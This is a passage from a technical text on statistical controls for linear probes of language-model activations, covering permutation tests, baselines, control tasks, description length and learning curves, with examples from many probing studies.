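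In the permutation test, a layer's accuracy is significant after correcting for the number of layers tested if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the best-layer accuracies from the label shuffles. The best layer's accuracy still tends to overestimate performance on new data, because the layer was chosen for its high accuracy. Nested cross-validation gives a fair estimate by choosing the layer without using the test data.

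High probe accuracy in several consecutive layers isn't independent confirmation of a signal. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) probed the 48 blocks of a protein-structure model for the places where other molecules bind. To find where this information first becomes readable, they considered requiring three consecutive layers above a 5 per cent threshold. With shuffled labels, 12 to 17 per cent of the accuracy curves met this requirement. Requiring five layers reduced the rate to 4 to 7 per cent. In simulations where neighbouring layers had a correlation of 0.9, the three-layer rule placed the start of a weak signal at layer 1, although the signal had been added only from layer 20.

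### Permutation tests in recent probing studies

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) followed nearly the whole procedure with 45 pairs of true and false sentences, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each of 200 shuffles, Vicidomini randomly swapped labels within pairs, repeated the search over the layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and recorded the highest AUC. These highest AUCs averaged 0.588, and their 95th percentile was 0.664. The original labels gave an AUC of 0.938, higher than in any shuffle, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005.

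These thresholds are specific to that method, which finds a direction from the differences within pairs and uses the labels only to decide which end means "true". An ordinary logistic probe on the same activations reached 0.989, but it can fit shuffled labels much more flexibly, so it needs its own permutation test.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) shows the effect of picking a layer just as clearly. Its probes classify answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect. With shuffled labels, the AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached as much as 0.622. The reported scores for the real labels also come from the layer that did best on the test set, so 0.5 is too low a baseline for them.

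*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used probes on 100 prompts to predict whether Llama-3.3-70B would ask for clarification instead of answering. It tested each layer separately, using 8,192 dimensions and nested cross-validation. From layer 16 onward, the real accuracy beat all 200 label shuffles, which gives p = 0.005 per layer. For the 20 layers probed, a Bonferroni correction would require 0.0025, which no result can reach with 200 shuffles. Recording the highest accuracy across layers for each shuffle would have corrected for the multiple tests without extra probes. The conclusion is hardly in doubt, though, because the accuracy peaked at 87 per cent, about seven standard errors above guessing.

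*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if its result is statistically significant and its mean accuracy is at least 5 per cent above that of probes trained on shuffled labels. The second condition is sensible because, with thousands of sentences or many repeated fits, even a tiny difference can be significant.

The main obstacle to doing all this is the amount of computation. The nested search over layers and penalties in the previous section took 8,406 probes, so repeating it for 1,000 shuffles would take 8.4 million. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a shortcut for least-squares probes such as ridge regression. With fixed folds and a fixed penalty, the test scores are a matrix multiplied by the list of labels. The matrix doesn't depend on the labels, so it can be calculated once per layer and reused for every shuffle.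 Logistic regression has no such shortcut. The study also uses a single statistic, fixed before the results were known, so it doesn't need to correct for the number of layers.

### When most answers are "no"

Suppose 60 of the 300 objects in Bogdan's object-feature task have a certain feature. A classifier that always answers "no" is right 80 per cent of the time without using the activations. This accuracy is called the majority baseline. It differs from feature to feature, so an accuracy well above the baseline for one feature may be no better than the baseline for another.

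Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a classifier that always answers "no" scores (0 + 100)/2 = 50 per cent. The table compares this classifier with an informative probe at two settings of b, the number that shifts the boundary. The AUC is calculated assuming that the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal spread.

| Classifier | Right on 60 objects with the feature | Right on 240 without it | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
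|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 240 | 80% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Probe, lenient b | 45 | 192 | 79% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Probe, strict b | 18 | 235 | 84% | 64% | 0.86 |

The lenient probe has lower accuracy than a classifier that doesn't use the activations at all. Its balanced accuracy shows that it is informative, but falls sharply when b changes, while its AUC stays the same. AUC is therefore the best of the three for testing whether the activations contain information about a rare feature. Balanced accuracy is more useful if the probe has to make yes-or-no decisions.

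*Diagnostic biases in translational bioinformatics* describes an SVM that averaged 72.7 per cent accuracy on breast cancer data by putting every sample in the same class. A linear SVM averaged 73.8 per cent, only about a point more, but its balanced accuracy was 59 per cent.

Balanced accuracy and AUC have a fixed chance level, but scores still vary around it by luck, and how much depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. If a probe guesses on classes of 60 and 240 objects, its balanced accuracy has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for two classes of 150. For AUC with 30 related and 30 unrelated pairs, the standard error is about 0.075, so a single probe needs an AUC of roughly 0.62 to be significantly above chance.

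A permutation test works with any of these measures. If it uses plain accuracy, the shuffled results will not centre on 50 per cent here, because the correct answer is "yes" for only a fifth of the objects. A probe that answers "yes" at random for a fifth of them scores 68 per cent on average, and one that always answers "no" scores 80.

### What shuffling rules out

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) give an early example with language models in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They probed five models of about 7 billion parameters each for properties such as whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. Their probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, which are more flexible than linear probes. When they shuffled the labels in both the training and test data, accuracy was at chance in every layer.

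They take chance accuracy on shuffled labels as a check that the probes are not powerful enough to memorise arbitrary patterns. But a probe that memorised every training sentence would also score at chance here, because the shuffled labels of new sentences are unrelated to those it memorised. They also treat accuracy on the real labels as equivalent to selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task. In a control task for words, each word keeps the same random label wherever it occurs, so memorising helps on the test data, which it cannot do when the labels of whole sentences are shuffled.

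A permutation test that repeats the whole analysis can rule out luck, the choice of the best layer and unequal classes as explanations for a high score. If the shuffling preserves groups of related texts, the test can also rule out leakage between them. It can't rule out surface cues. If the unrelated word pairs contain rarer words, shuffling breaks the labels' link to word frequency as well as to relatedness, so a probe that detects only rare words will easily beat the shuffled results. Beating them also doesn't show that the network learned the property in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) found that sentiment probes on the language model BERT beat guessing in every layer but did not beat probes on randomly reinitialised copies of the model.

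## Control experiments: untrained networks, random word labels and text-only classifiers

A probe can far outperform one trained on shuffled labels without detecting anything abstract. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to identify which of ten emotions a description conveys. The best probe was right 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10.6 per cent when trained on shuffled labels. But a classifier given only the words of the description reached 54.6 per cent. Word choice alone could therefore account for 44 points of the probe's 53-point advantage over shuffled labels.

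Several explanations can compete with abstract structure, and each needs its own control:

| Possible source of the accuracy | Control | Evidence against this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorises a label for each word | Random labels for words | Low accuracy on the random labels |
| Even an untrained network passes on enough information | The same network with random weights | Clearly higher accuracy with trained weights |
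| Some words go with some labels | A classifier that receives only the text | Higher accuracy for the probe, even when the wording misleads |
| The probe works out the property from a record of the words | New rules applied to the same texts | Lower accuracy under the new rules |

### Memorised words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced random word labels to check probes for parts of speech. The probes read ELMo, a 2018 language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, and chose among 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. The control task works like this:

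1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with common tags more likely.
3. Give this tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the random tags and test it on new sentences.

The control task gives each word a random tag. If "run" is assigned "adverb", it keeps that tag everywhere it appears. The tags follow no rule, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

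| Probe | Activations | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The network with one hidden layer beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task but by more than 21 points on the control task. Its high accuracy on parts of speech therefore reveals less about ELMo than the linear probe's does. The linear probe also memorised a lot, which is unsurprising given its roughly 46,000 weights and nearly 40,000 training sentences. When Hewitt and Liang restricted it to ten directions in the activations, its accuracy on the control task fell to 64.0 per cent, while its accuracy on the real task barely changed, at 97.0 per cent.

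High control accuracy shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but not whether it did. For parts of speech, memorising each word's usual tag is enough for high accuracy, because most words nearly always have the same tag. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained a probe on ELMo's initial word vectors, where each word has the same vector in every sentence, and it reached 93.7 per cent accuracy.

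Probes on ELMo's first layer are 0.6 points more accurate than probes on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy is slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. This could also explain any other accuracy peak in an early layer.

However, a layer can still depend heavily on wording even if probes have trouble recovering the words from it. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes had more trouble recovering the input token in the middle layers, yet errors due to wording were most common there.

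### Random labels for whole texts

An analogy's validity is a property of the whole text, so there is no obvious word to attach a random label to. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of sentences. Giving each text its own random label doesn't solve the problem because, as with shuffled labels, memorising the training labels doesn't help on the test texts. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned random answers from A to D to multiple-choice questions about images and used five-fold cross-validation, so its selectivity is just accuracy minus nominal chance.

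*Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly gave each sequence of symbols the labels of another sequence, and control accuracy stayed at the baseline in every layer. This control helps check for leakage, but it can't measure how much a probe memorises about recurring items.

A better method is to attach the random labels to a feature that recurs in both the training and the test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for position. Its probes separate successful from failed internal states taken from different points in a model's written reasoning. Success might be more common at some points than at others, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success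 rate. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the real probes' AUC was on average 0.263 higher than that of the second control, and on Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.284 higher, so they detected more than position.

The second control would also suit the story analogies, where noun overlap is the suspected cue. A researcher could group story pairs with similar noun overlap and shuffle the labels only within each group. If overlap nearly determines the label, shuffling will change few labels, and the control probe will do almost as well as the real one.

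For the 60 word pairs, folds that share no words already prevent the probe from using memorised words, but it could still generalise from similar words. For example, if "organ" occurs in a related pair in the training data, the probe may also classify a test pair containing "piano" as related. To measure this, one could assign random labels to whole categories, such as instruments or animals, instead of single words.

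### Untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* randomized all of BERT's weights, fed the model 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. A simple probe on these averages predicted whether a review was positive more accurately than chance in cross-validation. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions of a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs of people.

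The salmon result came from running many tests without correcting for their number. The probe's accuracy can have a different cause, because the words of a review do predict its sentiment and a random network passes on information about them. Suppose that each word v has a random vector e_v and occurs n_v times in a text of T words. Before the first layer, and ignoring word positions, the average activation is

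h = (1/T) Σ n_v e_v

and the probe's score is

w · h + b = (1/T) Σ n_v (w · e_v) + b

This is a weighted word count in which each word v has the weight w · e_v. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular in 768 dimensions, the number in the standard BERT model, so a probe can give "awful" a negative weight and "wonderful" a positive one without much changing the weights of other words. Random layers distort the vectors but don't erase them, because each block adds its output to the vector it received.

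Random layers can make a property easier for a probe to detect, because they mix information from neighbouring words into each vector. Voita and Titov classified the relation between two marked phrases, such as "shaman" and "herbs" in a sentence about a cure, where the herbs are the shaman's instrument. Their nonlinear probe scored 55.8 per cent on ELMo's initial word vectors, 68.9 with random layers on top of them, and 77.0 with the trained second layer. About 13 of the 21 points gained from context therefore did not require training the layers that supply it.

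*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a significance test in its appendix. The researchers train the same probe on the trained network and on copies with new random weights, then calculate the p-value as in a permutation test, with the copies in place of the shuffles. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so if the probe does as well on even one copy as on the trained network, the result is not significant at the 0.05 level.

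The sentiment probes from the previous section failed this test in every layer of BERT, although their advantage over the random copies grew with depth. The part-of-speech probes passed only in the middle layers, where they beat the random copies by much smaller margins than they beat the majority baseline. The researchers also repeated a published experiment on predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names, this time using the small model Pythia-160M. In this experiment, the random copies kept the trained word vectors, which already contained some geographical information, but the trained network's final layers still did significantly better.

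The conclusion depends on whether the untrained copies keep the trained word vectors. If they do, and only the layers are random, higher probe accuracy on the trained network shows that training the layers made the property easier to read. If the word vectors are random too, part of the difference may come from the trained word vectors alone. If the trained network does no better than the copies, the property may still be linearly decodable, but there is no evidence that training made it so.

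Bogdan's balanced analogies also need the untrained-network control, even though no single word predicts their validity. Random feed-forward blocks are nonlinear, so their outputs depend weakly on many combinations of words. With enough texts, a probe might find the combination that predicts validity, even in an untrained network.

### Text-only classifiers

A text-only baseline is a classifier that receives the words of each text but not the model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical one for recognising unsafe prompts. It counts how often each word occurs, gives rare words more weight than common ones (a scheme called TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression on the same folds as the probe. The researchers also tried pairs of adjacent words, short sequences of characters, and the length of the prompt, and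 compared the probe with the best baseline, which used sequences of characters.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model only to the extent that its accuracy exceeds both the majority baseline and the text-only baseline. However, it uses the probe's peak accuracy across layers, which favours the probe unless the layer is chosen on separate data.

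The lead of probes over text-only classifiers varies a lot. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), probes sorted questions into six levels of cognitive demand, such as recalling or analysing, with about 90 per cent accuracy. A classifier using only word counts reached 73 per cent, and guessing would give 16.7. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes classified the steps in a model's written reasoning. They did better than a text-only classifier overall, but the text-only classifier was slightly ahead on steps that break a problem into parts, because such steps tend to use stock phrases.

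The model computes every activation from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text-only classifier could always match the probe by doing the same computation. Beating a text-only classifier therefore doesn't show that the activations contain information that the text lacks. The comparison is informative because the baseline is limited to word counts, so its accuracy shows how well vocabulary alone predicts the labels. In the balanced analogies, a word-count classifier can't do better than chance.

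### When the wording misleads

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested probes on queries written to mislead classifiers that rely on typical words. They classified requests to an AI assistant by three yes-or-no properties:

- Source: whether the answer requires outside information.
- Transformation: whether it requires calculation or other processing.
- World effect: whether the request changes something, as booking a flight does.

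Each property had its own linear probe, trained on 1,600 queries and tested on 920 others. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three properties right for 94.0 per cent of the test queries. Three text-only classifiers scored between 83.3 and 86.0 per cent, and guessing would average 12.5 per cent.

A further 220 queries each contained a misleading cue about one property. For example, one query mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that current inventory must be checked, but the answer is in the query. In the table, each property's column covers only the queries with a misleading cue about that property, and the last column covers all 220.

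| Accuracy on misleading queries | Source | Transformation | World effect | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama probe | 72.7 | 67.1 | 97.3 | 60.5 |
| Words and word pairs | 61.0 | 44.3 | 79.5 | 38.6 |
| Words and character sequences | 64.9 | 44.3 | 76.7 | 35.9 |
| Sentence embedding from another model | 55.8 | 55.7 | 75.3 | 37.3 |

The probe's accuracy on all three properties fell by 34 points, so much of its success on the main test may have depended on typical wording. A different language model wrote the misleading queries, and their style could also have contributed to the drop. But the world-effect probe lost only two points, so the new style alone doesn't sharply lower every probe's accuracy. The choice of layer may have added to the drop, because Choo and colleagues picked each probe's layer on ordinary queries, which gave them no reason to prefer layers that are less sensitive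 to misleading cues. To separate the effect of the cue from that of the style, one could have the model that wrote the misleading queries write matching ones without the cue.

The text-only classifiers lost even more, 45 to 50 points, so the probe's lead over them grew from 8–11 points to 22–25. With 220 queries, the standard error of the probe's score is about 3.3 points, so chance does not explain a lead this large. The results were similar for three other models, whose probes scored 58.2 to 62.3 per cent. The activations therefore contain usable information beyond what these baselines capture.

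This result does not show that Llama represents "needs outside information" as such. Llama probably also encodes the meanings of words in context better than the sentence-embedding model does, and this alone could help a linear probe. A stronger embedding model would be a harder baseline to beat. The case for abstract structure is strongest for world effect, but this property is also the closest of the three to the query's wording. Choo and colleagues define it by the literal verbs in the query, so "Find a hotel" does not count as a change even if the user means to book one.

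### Probes that work from a record of the words

A probe that receives the vector of only one word can still recover some of the surrounding words, although researchers often assume that such a probe can't analyse the sentence. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) tested this assumption by training small neural networks to name a word's neighbours from its vector alone. With BERT's best layers, these probes correctly named the next word 62.3 per cent of the time and the previous word 51.2 per cent of the time, out of a vocabulary of 8,282 words. Accuracy was 24.2 per cent for words two steps away and 14.7 per cent for words three steps away.

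A probe for grammatical relations could therefore use a partial record of the surrounding words instead of any grammar in the activations. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that the usual controls can't rule it out. Random labels test only memorisation, and a network's initial word vectors contain no context. Random layers supply context, but training may improve on them only by preserving the neighbouring words better.

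Their results also suggest another reading of layer-by-layer curves. A word's immediate neighbours were easiest to recover from BERT's vectors in layers 2 and 3, and words two steps away in layer 6. Some properties might therefore peak later simply because they depend on more distant words, not because they are more abstract. Bogdan's analogy probes, for example, had to connect words further apart than the relatedness probes did.

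Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested a similar explanation. They trained a language model on 500,000 short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each program came after five examples of the grid before and after running it, but the training text never included the states in between. They then used probes to predict the robot's direction, its position, and whether an obstacle was ahead from the model's activations as it wrote new programs. The explanation they tested is that the activations might contain only a record of the instructions, from which the probe computes what they do.

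Random labels for each state can't test this, because they would destroy the rules that connect instructions to states. Jin and Rinard instead gave the instructions new meanings:

1. Keep the model, its programs and its activations unchanged.
2. Reassign the instructions, for instance so that "turn right" means "turn left" and vice versa.
3. Run the same programs with the new meanings and note the robot's new states.
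4. Train a new probe to predict these states from the old activations.

If the activations contained only a record of the instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings about as well as the old ones. The table gives the geometric mean of the accuracies on the three features.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All instructions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
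| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe was more accurate with the original meanings, which is evidence that the model had already computed something about the robot's state. Swapping left and right is the fairer comparison, because without obstacles it only mirrors the robot's path, whereas the other change may create a harder task. Accuracy dropped least for the probe with two hidden layers, presumably because a more flexible probe can do more of the computation itself.

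One other explanation remains, because the model also received the grids that each program was supposed to produce, and these fit the original meanings but not the new ones. A probe could therefore gain some accuracy from information about the robot's destination, even if the model didn't track the steps in between.

A similar control for the balanced analogies would need a rule that is as complex as validity but that we have no reason to expect the network to represent. For example, half of the texts could open with "Like" and half with "Just as". The control label could be positive for "Like" texts that name the younger thing first and "Just as" texts that name the older thing first. As with validity, no single word predicts this label. If a linear probe learned both rules equally well, that would suggest that many arbitrary combinations can be read from the network, and the probe's success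 on analogies would be weak evidence that the network represents validity.

### Description length instead of accuracy

Voita and Titov propose measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine a sender who has all activations and labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. In the version called online coding, the sender transmits them in S blocks, and both sides retrain the same probe after each block:

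L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ(i=1..S−1) log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

Here K is the number of classes, t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ(block i+1) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in block i+1. If a probe learns quickly, the later blocks need a shorter code.

For 60 texts with two classes, sending the labels without a probe takes 60 bits. Suppose that the sender uses a probe and blocks of 10, 10, 20 and 20 labels:

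| Block | Probability the probe gives each correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.5 (no probe yet) | 10.0 |
| Next 10 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| Next 20 | 0.7 | 10.3 |
| Last 20 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Total | | 34.1 |

The alternative, variational coding, transmits the probe's weights as well as the labels, so a complicated probe costs more.

On ELMo's initial word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe predicted Hewitt and Liang's random tags more accurately than real parts of speech (96.3 against 93.7 per cent). A random tag depends only on the word, while a real one can change with the sentence. The online code, which measures description length, was still much longer for the random tags (302 against 173 kilobits) because the probe had to learn them word by word. The real task had the shorter description length in all ten probe designs they tried, but the higher accuracy in only two.

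The main objection is that description length depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, compare two ways of representing the same data. One contains the label with some errors, so a probe learns quickly but never becomes perfect. The other contains raw information from which a probe can learn to compute the label exactly, but only from many examples. The first has the shorter code on a small dataset and the second on a large one, so a ranking based on 60 texts might reverse with 6,000. On small datasets, the length of the online code also varies with the order of the examples, so researchers should average it over many random orders.

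Variational coding requires choosing which weights to treat as likely before training, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the result depends strongly on this choice. Voita and Titov found that the two codes agreed well, but their part-of-speech data had 950,000 training labels. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends plotting accuracy against the probe's complexity instead of reducing both to one number.

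*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues against penalising complex probes at all. It recommends using the best-performing probe, however complex, because that probe gives the closest estimate of how much information the activations contain. This makes sense for testing whether the information is present, but not for testing whether the network has already made it easy to read.

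Measuring description length doesn't make up for a lack of data either. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) proves that control tasks and both kinds of description-length code have the same form of statistical limit as accuracy. A short code shows only that the labels are easy to learn from the activations, possibly because of a surface cue.

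## Learning curves: how accuracy changes with the number of examples

A learning curve plots a probe's test accuracy against the number of training examples. To draw one, a researcher trains the same kind of probe on, say, 10, 20, 40 and 80 texts and tests each probe on the same held-out texts. Small training sets differ a lot from one another, so each size needs several random draws, and the curve shows the average accuracy across them.

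If the curve is still rising at the largest size, the probe needs more data and its accuracy understates what a linear probe could read from the activations. If the curve has levelled off, more examples of the same kind will not raise its accuracy.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) plots learning curves for probes that monitor conversations with an AI assistant. The probes detect whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each probe computes a linear score for every token from the activations of Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open Google model, and takes a weighted average of the scores. The table shows the AUC of probes trained on real conversations, averaged over several test sets and eight random draws per training set size.

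| Training conversations | High stakes | Harmful reply | Follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.733 | 0.612 | 0.582 |
| 30 | 0.840 | 0.820 | 0.647 |
| 80 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.789 |
| 170 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.932 |
| Largest size tried | 0.961 (590) | 0.948 (170) | 0.969 (300) |

Harm looks much easier to read from the activations than instruction following with 80 conversations, but almost equally easy with 170. A comparison at a single dataset size therefore can't separate how readable a property is from how many examples the probe needs. Comparing Bogdan's accuracies for relatedness and analogies has the same problem, because the two datasets are small and differ in size.

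### Flat and falling curves

A curve can also be flat because it has not started to rise yet. Checkervarty trained other probes on conversations written by language models. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote them from a general description of instruction following, the AUC was 0.553 with 10 conversations and 0.559 with 110, but it rose to 0.606 with 170 and 0.665 with 590. The results with real conversations show that much more information about instruction following was readable from the activations. Someone who stopped at 110 generated conversations might have concluded that the activations contain almost none.

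Weak signals produce this pattern even with perfect training data. A signal that gives 55 per cent accuracy with 60 texts and 3,072 dimensions gives only about 58 per cent with 120 texts and 61 per cent with 240, according to the formula for expected test accuracy in the section on geometry. Those gains are smaller than the standard error of an accuracy measured on 60 texts. A flat curve near chance is therefore weak evidence that the signal is absent, unless the curve covers a wide range of training set sizes.

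More data can even make a probe worse. When a probe was trained on conversations that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote from the same general description, its AUC rose to 0.778 at 80 examples and then fell to 0.712 at 590. This is probably because the generated conversations differed from the test conversations, and the probe increasingly learned features specific to the generated ones. When the prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, the AUC at 590 examples was 0.879. The training data therefore caused the fall, and more examples from the same source would not have fixed it.

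### How a learning curve changes a null result

Learning curves are especially useful when a probe finds nothing. *Before the Choice* tests whether a language model that chooses between two paths also represents the path it rejects. Gemma-4-31B-it received text descriptions of small mazes and answered A or B. The probe took the activation just before the model's answer, a vector of 5,376 numbers, and compared it with a vector for each answer the probe could give.

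In the main test, the rejected branch had two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Each maze came in two versions, with the reward and the dead end swapped. The probe correctly identified the continuation with the reward 47.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This could mean that the activation lacked the information or that the probe was unable to read it. To find out, the study used a positive control, a task on which a working probe should succeed. The probe had to name the first stop on the path the model had chosen, out of twelve candidates. The prompt states this stop outright. The study required a score of 0.80 before it would interpret a failure on the main test, and the control fell short. Even at a better layer, found afterwards, it reached only 0.752, but the curve was still rising:

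| Training mazes | Control score |
|---|---|
| about 218 | 0.394 |
| 421 | 0.621 |
| 852 | 0.752 |

*Before the Choice* counts the first null result as inconclusive, because a probe that often fails to find the first stop on the chosen path can't provide much evidence about the rejected one. The learning curve also suggested that more data would help. The two doublings of the data raised the score by 0.227 and then 0.131. If the next gain had shrunk in the same proportion, another doubling would have brought the score to about 0.83.

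The study then generated 3,000 more mazes. On held-out mazes, the control reached 0.886, while accuracy on the rejected continuation was 52.1 per cent (95 per cent interval 48.0 to 55.7). This second null result is more informative because the probe would have detected a signal as easy to read as the control.

A weaker signal could still have gone undetected. In a closer control, the probe had to identify which continuation of the *chosen* branch led to the reward. It was right 75.6 per cent of the time, although the conditions were not fully matched. By this point, the shortage was of test data rather than training data. If the true accuracy on the rejected branch were 52 per cent, a new test with about 600 groups of related mazes would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting it, so the study did not run one.

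In an earlier version of the task, a rise in accuracy with more examples would not have shown whether the model represents the path it rejects. The second step had only two possible stops, one on each branch, so a probe could identify the chosen stop and infer the rejected one by elimination. A control that did this got both versions of a maze right 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.8 per cent for the direct probe for the rejected stop.

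For the 60 word pairs, a positive control could be to train the probe to predict whether the second word names a living thing, with the same number of pairs and the same folds. If the probe fails on that too, its failure on relatedness is little evidence that the model doesn't represent relatedness. If it succeeds, relatedness may still be a weaker signal that takes more pairs to detect.

### More examples or more kinds of example

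To compare how much data different properties need, Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUC with n training examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets the curve's steepness. At n = m, the AUC has risen halfway from L to U, so Checkervarty calls m the half-gain size. With generated conversations, the median half-gain size was 22 examples for high stakes, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

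Instruction following might need more data because each kind of failure is hard to learn, or because the kinds have little in common. Its six test sets include refusals of harmless questions and answers that contradict a supplied document, for example. Checkervarty separated the two explanations by training probes on one kind of conversation, on the whole mixture, and on the mixture without the kind used for testing. These are the median results with real conversations:

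| Property | Half-gain size, same kind only | Half-gain size, mixture | Share of the gain left without that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 12 | 16 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 9 | 20 | 76% |
| Follows the instruction | 17 | 75 | 51% |

When all the examples are of one kind, a probe learns instruction following almost as fast as the other two properties. It needs far more examples when the kinds are mixed, because examples of one kind do little to improve its accuracy on the others. For real conversations, Checkervarty attributes 66 per cent of the difference in half-gain size, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this lack of coverage, and for generated ones 79 per cent.

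There is also a rough rule for planning. If a property has K kinds, and a probe trained on one kind reaches an average AUC of T on the others, a mixture needs about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind. If the probe transfers perfectly, R is 1. If it only guesses on the other kinds, R is K. For instruction following, K is 6 and T is 0.59 on real conversations, so R is 5.1 and the half-gain size should be about 17 × 5.1 = 87. The measured value was 75. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured R on 12 of 14 test sets with real conversations, but on only eight of 13 with generated ones.

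The individual half-gain sizes are rough estimates. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95 per cent interval for m spans more than a factor of ten. The sizes for generated data also exclude the 290 to 1,908 labelled real conversations per property that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training. The finding about coverage is better supported because it appears with both real and generated conversations, but it is based on only three properties.

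Relatedness could well behave like instruction following. A church and an organ are related because one is found in the other, a dog and a beagle because one is a type of the other. A set of 30 related pairs may include only a few examples of each relation. If the model encodes these relations differently, accuracy will then rise slowly as examples are added, even if each relation is easy to decode on its own. In that case, collecting several examples of each relation would help more than adding pairs of whatever kind is easiest to find.

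### Very few positive examples

Often examples of one class are scarce while examples of the other are easy to collect. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with as few as one to ten positive examples. One task was to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The other was to recognise dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to questions it had answered correctly when the prompt did not pressure it to lie.

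The table compares balanced training sets with sets that had the same positives but many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). It gives the average gain in AUC from the extra negatives, over ten random seeds.

| Positive examples | Spam | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

A calculation with the difference of class means shows why the gain is limited. If the noise has variance 1 in every dimension, n₊ positives and n₋ negatives leave an error in w with variance

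(1/n₊ + 1/n₋) / 4

per dimension. With five examples of each class, this is 0.1. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is about 0.05, the same as with ten of each. Even unlimited negatives are therefore worth no more to this probe than doubling a balanced dataset. Doubling helps where the learning curve is steep and does little once it has levelled off, which fits the table. Logistic regression could gain more, because the negatives also show in which directions activations vary for reasons unrelated to the label.

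Synthetic positive examples helped only when there were few of them per real example. Tyagi and Heimersheim used the language model GPT-4o mini to write spam emails modelled on real ones. For the five best probes, adding one synthetic email per real one raised the AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Across all 13 probe designs, two synthetic emails per real one worked best. Performance got worse when synthetic emails made the positive class 10 or 20 times larger, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were nearly alike, and performance fell most for probes based on class averages, presumably because many similar emails pull the average towards themselves.

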